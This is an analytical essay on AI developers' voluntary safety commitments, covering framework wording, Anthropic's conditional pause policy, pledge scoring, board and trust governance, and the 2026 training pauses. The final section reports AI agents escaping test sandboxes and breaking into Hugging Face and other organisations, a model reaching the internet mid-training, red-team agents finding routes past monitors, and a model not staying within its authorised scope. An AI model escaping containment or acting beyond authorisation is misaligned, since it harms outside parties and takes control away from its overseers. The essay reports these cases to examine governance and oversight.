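Much of a company's freedom to depart from its framework comes from the wording. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by considering one briefly and then continuing development. Google DeepMind uses such phrasing more than Meta does, which is why Meta is slightly ahead in the table.

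Companies can also amend their policies. Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the trust, and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stopped requiring that standard to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that only a few employees could steal one. That may well be right, but a company that could not meet its own standard would have reason to make the same change. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish what they changed and why. Anthropic does publish a log of its changes.

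In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, and the list is still online (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months. It deserves credit for reporting the lapses, since outsiders would probably never have known about them otherwise. Outsiders cannot tell how many lapses there were at companies that published no such list.

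#### When rivals are careless

A third way out of a commitment depends on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

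These conditions rule out a casual or secret retreat, but they still let the least careful company influence the others. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10. Two companies work at level 8, and a third, which has promised nothing, releases a dangerous model at level 2. Both careful companies could now drop to level 3 and still be more protective than the third. Each could also argue that its own model adds little danger when a worse one is already available, and each might be right. Stelling and colleagues report that several companies measure risk against competitors, and warn that this practice could lead to this kind of collective weakening.

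In February 2026 Anthropic went further, in version 3.0 of its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update the policy has had. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do, and it no longer promises to follow the second list alone. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and depend on its competitors:

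| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
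| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The policy lists only the first three situations. It leaves open the fourth, which is the race in the economic models. If Anthropic goes ahead on the grounds that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the trust must approve the risk report, and the company must publish how it compared itself with its rivals and what it did to press for regulation. These requirements would make it harder to go ahead quietly.

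### Anthropic's reasons and the reply

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. American politics had turned against regulation, so government was not stepping in as the company had hoped. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more powerful models. The policy institute RAND, for instance, has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

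Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

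In Gan's model, by contrast, a company that slows down alone lowers the risk. But all the companies in the model are equally dangerous for a given amount of research. Anthropic's argument holds only if the company is safer than whoever would take its place, by enough to outweigh the danger of its own work. It may be, but its rivals could easily believe the same about themselves, and then nobody would pause.

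A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the old policy read as an unconditional promise. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent promises, it could have said so from the start, and called the difference between a conditional and an unconditional promise "massive". On this view, the company changed the substance of its commitment, and anyone who relied on the old one, such as an employee deciding where to work, had relied on something the company was free to withdraw.

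The commenter is right about the text, though the promise was probably never a credible commitment. Keeping it would have hurt Anthropic most when a rival was close behind, and only the company's reputation kept it from dropping the promise. The 2026 policy is a more honest description of what a company in that position would likely do.

A conditional promise can also be more useful than it sounds, because the threat to race sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But that threat depends on seeing what rivals do, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Its promise requires a delay on competitors' account only if it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so without that evidence it can continue development.

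A few months later, in August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. The old framework evidently had some force, since OpenAI applied its highest level to its own most advanced model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. But a company that rewrites its rules just as they start to restrict it will attract suspicion, even if the old rules are out of date.

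By November, OpenAI was describing a layered approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out how the company contains models during research, monitors them when its staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. OpenAI's public list of safety posts, *Safety*, showed nothing titled as a new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November.

On 30 November OpenAI called on the leading developers to accept common thresholds and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. RBC-Ukraine reported the proposal in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it"). OpenAI and Anthropic have now both said publicly that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, and both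 want a rule that also binds their rivals.

### How the White House pledges scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions that used the commitments' own words, such as whether the company limits access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it. For each question, they gave a company a point if they found enough evidence in documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately answered all 480 questions, 30 for each of the sixteen companies, and agreed on 76%. About half of the answers were yes, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled each score.

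Companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which signed last and had only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publish capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
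| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives both figures for model weights. They differ only because Wang and colleagues list Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the companies with no points on this commitment but give it full marks in their detailed scores. Weight security ranks last with either figure.

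### Whether the cheap promises fared better

The promises that companies kept best were mostly convenient ones. All sixteen companies published what their models can do, which also helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and these let the institute test their models directly.

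The 92% score for marking audio and images overstates how well the companies did, because eight of the sixteen did not make models that produce either and so scored well without having to do anything. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that had developed a standard for marking such content, so they were promising to use a technique they had helped to create.

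Protecting model weights is expensive, and customers do not notice it. But a careful company might also keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves, and lose points as a result. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for weight security, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves much.

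Cost does not explain all the low scores. Paying outsiders to find flaws is cheap by these companies' standards, yet half of them scored zero on that promise. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, which is cheaper still. The lowest-scoring promises seem to include some that would have brought a company bad news or little commercial benefit, as well as expensive ones. Eight averages are too few to separate these explanations, and some questions were vague enough that the scores depended partly on how the scorers interpreted them.

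### What the Frontier Model Forum has delivered

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the month of the first White House pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum has published technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice, partly to help its members meet their voluntary commitments, and has described the elements those frameworks share. It also lets members discuss new capabilities and dangers privately. Seven companies earned the White House study's point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, most of them through their membership in the forum.

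The forum's six members were also the six highest scorers in the study, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Responsible Care, by contrast, attracted the heavier polluters. But King and Lenox measured emissions, whereas Wang and colleagues measured what companies had published. Large developers with many safety researchers and safety work to report were the most likely to found such a forum, so they might have scored just as well without it.

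The forum seems to have been useful for developing and spreading methods that benefit all its members and that they can share while giving up little competitive advantage. It has done less to close the firm-industry gap. Six member companies met regularly and published guidance on safety frameworks, yet their own frameworks scored between 18% and 34% in the SaferAI study. In 2025 and 2026, two of the founding companies gave themselves more room to respond to careless rivals. They would have had less need for that room if membership had assured each company that the others would hold back.

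### Publication and conduct

Both scored studies rate companies on what they disclose, so a company gets no points for protecting its weights well if it doesn't say so, and gets full marks for describing a good security programme even if it neglects it. Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company would not have lost points if journalists had caught it breaking a promise. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse there.

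The framework scores are even less direct evidence of conduct, because they rate what a company promised, not whether it kept the promise. xAI received credit for committing to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether thresholds were low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third of the twelve. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it affected the scoring.

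Companies' own accounts are not a reliable guide to whether they kept their promises. Salesforce said publicly that its bug bounty programme met its White House commitment, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public releases as information sharing, though it had promised to share information with other companies and governments.

Broader indices include the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rates companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 questions about how companies build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The results depend heavily on what each index counts. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind higher and another project, AI Lab Watch,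 gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Wang and colleagues note that companies' lack of openness about what happens inside them has limited all such assessments. An index can usefully embarrass a company into publishing more, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to inspect a training run.

A score also cannot show what a company would have done without the promise. The first seven companies to sign the White House pledges averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than a year to comply, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were doing more of what they promised before they signed. Their study scored only signatories, and only once, so it could not compare them with companies that had not signed or with their own past, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

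Anthropic's classifiers for biological and chemical weapons are the best example of a promise that changed what a company did. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, and that some other developers later adopted similar defences. It also says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, unlike some of the safeguards it expects to need for more powerful models. This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway once its models began passing biology tests.

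## Boards, trusts and charters under commercial pressure

A safety framework leaves the hardest decisions to a chief executive and a board, so it matters who can replace them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Directors who kept giving up profit to protect the public could expect the shareholders to vote them out. Several AI developers have changed this arrangement to give more weight to aims other than profit.

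| Device | What it changes | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity chooses the company's directors | The charity's board, and the state attorneys general who supervise charities |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Trustees with no financial interest choose most of the directors | The trustees |
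| Founder-controlled shares | Founders can outvote all other shareholders | The founders |
| Board safety committee | A few directors review risky decisions | The board that set it up |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report dangers without losing their jobs | The employee, through the courts |

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

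In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that doubt into account.

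The same freedom applies to safety. In the earlier example, a $10 billion measure saved a $1 trillion company $5 billion in expected losses and saved society $100 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly count the $100 billion when deciding whether to buy the measure, but they can still decline. Delaware law protects either decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict. A board that read a careful risk report and then released the model anyway would probably be protected in court.

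Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue over it. In a private company, the shareholders suing need to hold 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's offering, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, while 2% of the company would have cost around $30 billion. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue. But shareholders who think the directors have been too cautious can use the same right.

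Courts have little experience with such cases. Publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than the AI companies. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, needing more money than donors were likely to give, it created a company that could take investment but capped the returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, so it did little to weaken the pressure to grow. The nonprofit's board was the stronger safeguard, because it controlled the company and owed its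 duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision; the other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. No investor had the legal power to stop them, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

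After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had the money, computing power and job vacancies to offer to hire him, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if the company collapsed. If the board had held firm, it might have ended up controlling a company with almost no staff. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

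Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had thought OpenAI's structure was worth trying, but their experience convinced them that governments needed to regulate the industry. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in the same magazine. They cited an outside law firm's review, which found that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The review also found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

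If the review is right, the crisis was a poor test of whether directors would stop a dangerous model, because they were not trying to stop one. Toner and McCauley's conclusion still partly holds, because staff and investors could have made the same threats against a board that was trying to delay a release, and the reasons for a delay might have been just as hard to explain in public. But the board gave little warning and almost no explanation. A board that had prepared its case and won over some senior researchers might have kept enough of the staff to hold out.

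### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can act to protect a charity's assets. In October 2025 it replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%.

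Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for not objecting. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order precautions, including halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the attorney general must receive advance notice of major governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a separate agreement with the company, which also promised to stay in the state.

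On paper, these conditions are stricter about safety than Anthropic's charter, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. They are also unusual among the arrangements discussed here because public officials oversee them. But the officials can act only on what they learn. Nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board at the outset also sat on the company's board, so those directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

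A private lawsuit was too slow to prevent the restructuring. Musk, an early donor, sued in 2024 to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later.

### Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that pays no dividend and exists only to elect and remove directors. The trust can fill four of the seven board seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It is designed to have five trustees, who elect their own successors and have no financial interest in the company. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

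The trust has appointed Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and, it seems, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). With only six directors, the trust's three could at best tie with the other three, and the chief executive had the casting vote unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months the trust had not chosen a majority of the board, as it was designed to do, and this happened without anyone needing to override it.

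The trust may have less control over the fourth seat than it appears to. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated summary of press reports, describes three seats that the trust fills on its own and a fourth that also needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. It predicts that the founders will control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is appointing its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, to the committee. If the summary is accurate, the founders could block the director who would give the trust its majority.

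The founders can also abolish the trust, though NPR reports that all seven must agree and a majority of shareholders' votes must support it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold a model back for a few months of extra tests, founders and employees could ally against them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads the share prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The unanimity requirement protects the trust, since any one founder can save it by refusing. But the seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, so they may agree on this too.

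Outsiders took a long time to learn even this much. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. In early October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. The company disclosed much more about how the trust works when it had to explain itself to investors.

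The trustees might also fail to recognise a safety problem. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, left the trust in April 2024 to work for the government's AI Safety Institute. Its present chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust could hire expert advisers, but trustees who had to rely on Anthropic's own researchers would find it hard to overrule them.

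The trust and the founders have never had a public fight. Gadinis told NPR that they were aligned when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, and that the company felt it was ahead of its rivals at the time. We can learn something from this about what the founders wanted, but little about the trust, which matters most when it disagrees with them.

OpenAI's board had complete legal authority over the chief executive and still could not keep him out, so legal authority is not always enough. There are too few cases to show how often such mechanisms fail. They also cannot show whether Anthropic's would do better, because the two companies differ in their founders, staff and investors as well as their charters. Successes are hard to see, because a board that privately talks its chief executive out of a risky release may leave no public trace. Outsiders may then be unable to distinguish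 it from a board that never asks about the risk.

### What a share offering changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 and they opened at $111.50, which put its market value at around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for its own offering in June but has delayed it, and Brockman said in November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027, Reuters reported in *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

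Anthropic's founders made sure that new shareholders could not vote them out. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared drafts of the prospectus and found that the first left control with the trust, while a later one added a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share. If they cannot agree, it is voted in the same proportions as the other shares. So if Anthropic delayed a model and the share price fell, investors could sell their shares or sue, but they could not replace the board.

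Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public purpose might lead some investors to pay less for the company. Investors bought eagerly, even though the prospectus also warned that this purpose could lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities. They may value caution, or they may doubt that Anthropic will often be cautious at their expense.

#### The founders' and employees' own money

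The founders' votes do not protect them from a falling share price. Each founder owns more than $20 billion of stock, so a 10% fall would cost each over $2 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so about $1.6 billion of that loss would reduce what they give and $400 million would reduce what they keep. The pledge weakens their selfish reason to protect the price, but a founder who has promised billions to charity may come to see a high price as good for the world.

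Employees face similar pressure. NPR estimates their combined holdings at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million for each of 5,300 people, or at most $17 million if the total includes the founders' stakes. OpenAI's staff had much less money at stake when they revolted in 2023. If Tallarita is right that employees could help the founders overrule the trust, people with these holdings would be deciding whether a costly delay was worthwhile.

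#### The suppliers

Anthropic's biggest commercial pressure may come from its suppliers. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of sales. The company had $131 billion in hand before the listing, and its share sales have since added about $105 billion. That money would easily cover a delay of some months. But Anthropic has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep growing very fast, and no trust or special share releases it from those contracts.

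Amodei used the listing to promise that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He argued that the money made the company stronger and so better able to do the right thing. That is plausible if the right thing is a short delay. However, his promise goes further than the company's written policy, which does not commit it to delay when a careless rival is close behind. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The company's rules give investors and employees little basis for holding it to Amodei's promise.

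### When founders have the votes

Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled Meta through shares with extra votes, although he owns a much smaller part of its stock. He can therefore ignore both investors who want faster profits and those who want more safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety.

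Founder control keeps a company cautious only as long as the founders are cautious. Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will approve its safety criteria for releasing models, but he has enough votes to replace the directors. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat safer because four founders must agree before they can direct their special share, so one founder's change of mind is not enough. Once most of the founders have left, the special share disappears and the board moves to overlapping three-year terms, which make a quick hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on.

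Investors can also challenge founder control in court. In October 2026, a lawsuit in Delaware contested Meta's plan to preserve Zuckerberg's majority. Legal 500 advises founders to write such powers into the charter before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic did.

### Staff who object

People other than boards and founders can also change what a company does. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, survey the influence of managers, workers and investors inside a company, and of partners, competitors, industry groups, nonprofits, the media, the public and governments outside it. They find that these groups achieve most when they work together. One of their cases is Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested in 2018, the press covered the dispute, and Google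 did not renew the contract.

Protest of that kind depends on employees who know what the company is doing and are willing to say so. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Until OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports, the people who knew most about its safety work could have lost a lot of money by discussing it.

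Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law, so they often don't protect an AI company's employee who reports something very dangerous but legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

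This protection covers only staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a danger while doing other work would have to rely on the older laws. No law protects the value of an employee's shares, so an Anthropic researcher with $10 million of stock who reported a danger would keep their job but lose $1 million if the share price fell by 10%.

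## Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training or held back a model for safety reasons, although no law required it. These cases are the best direct evidence of what developers will give up voluntarily.

| Case | Trigger | What the company stopped or limited | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April | Its hacking ability | General release | Limited access from the start |
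| OpenAI, August | A break-in by its agents, and signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level | Training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by its models during tests | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
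| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September | The Critical level for cybersecurity | Public access to advanced hacking features | From its launch on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do | Planned October release | Still held back on 18 November |

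As far as anyone has disclosed, the companies' own leaders made all of these decisions. OpenAI's internal safety group and its foundation's safety committee may review such judgements, but the announcement of the August pause attributes the decision only to "we". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

### OpenAI's August pause

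In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. The agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails because it expected them to stay inside the sandbox. Its president, Greg Brockman, admitted in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

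OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It described both steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took them because of the break-in and because of preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

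OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers. It deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype that was involved in the break-in and that, according to OpenAI (2026), it had never intended to release.

OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. Under the new system, staff receive an urgent alert if a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule is stricter than most of the wording in safety frameworks because it calls for a pause when staff are uncertain, not just a discussion about whether to pause. However, only OpenAI's staff apply the rule, and nobody outside the company can see how often they let an activity continue.

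### The September pause and how it ended

Despite the August repairs, on 20 September a model in a training environment that should have been offline reached the internet and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services that OpenAI had left with limited internet access for tasks such as logging. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's statement that none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit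 and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI had already tightened its network security in August and judged the network safe enough to resume training. Either it had not searched hard enough for weaknesses then, or it had not known how to find them. OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that its repairs were adequate, in August or in October.

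The pause has ended, but as of 18 November OpenAI was still training its frontier models without live internet access, giving them a large stored copy of web pages to practise on instead. It intends to continue until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change.

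People who knew the work had thought this impractical. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. In September an OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that almost all his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just disconnect its models, which he thought showed how little the public understood about training. A month later OpenAI announced something fairly close to what the commenters wanted. When a company says a precaution is unworkable, that may be partly because it has been under little pressure to make it work.

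OpenAI also changed its view of what should come before training. Three days before it resumed, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described producing such safety cases as an aspiration it was working towards.

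### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic had similar incidents, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them as less severe. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

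This pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September, since it affected only particular tests and training tasks. A narrow fault may require only a narrow pause, but the company that caused the fault also decided how widely to look for others.

### Models kept from the public

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has withheld a model from sale by trying to buy it. They have no comparable way to check a training pause. A company could announce a pause, keep training in another building, and expect at least some delay before anyone found out. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this.

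Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI began selling Astra in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities, though OpenAI plans to widen that access over time. Both companies gave up some sales of advanced hacking features to legitimate security firms.

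Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. An agent that does things nobody authorised is dangerous to outsiders, but it is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers might well have held it back too. Limits on hacking features are better evidence that a company takes harm to outsiders into account, because many customers want those features and the victims of misuse are mostly other people.

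Withholding a model from the public also does not limit what it does inside the company. OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so even the strictest release policy would not have prevented it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so would reduce misuse by customers but not the danger from models inside the company, which caused most of the 2026 pauses.

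### What the restraint cost

OpenAI said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The one figure it published is the monitoring overhead of about 20%, which applies only to the computing power it monitors, so monitoring must add less than 20% to its total computing bill. That expense is noticeable but would hardly stop a project.

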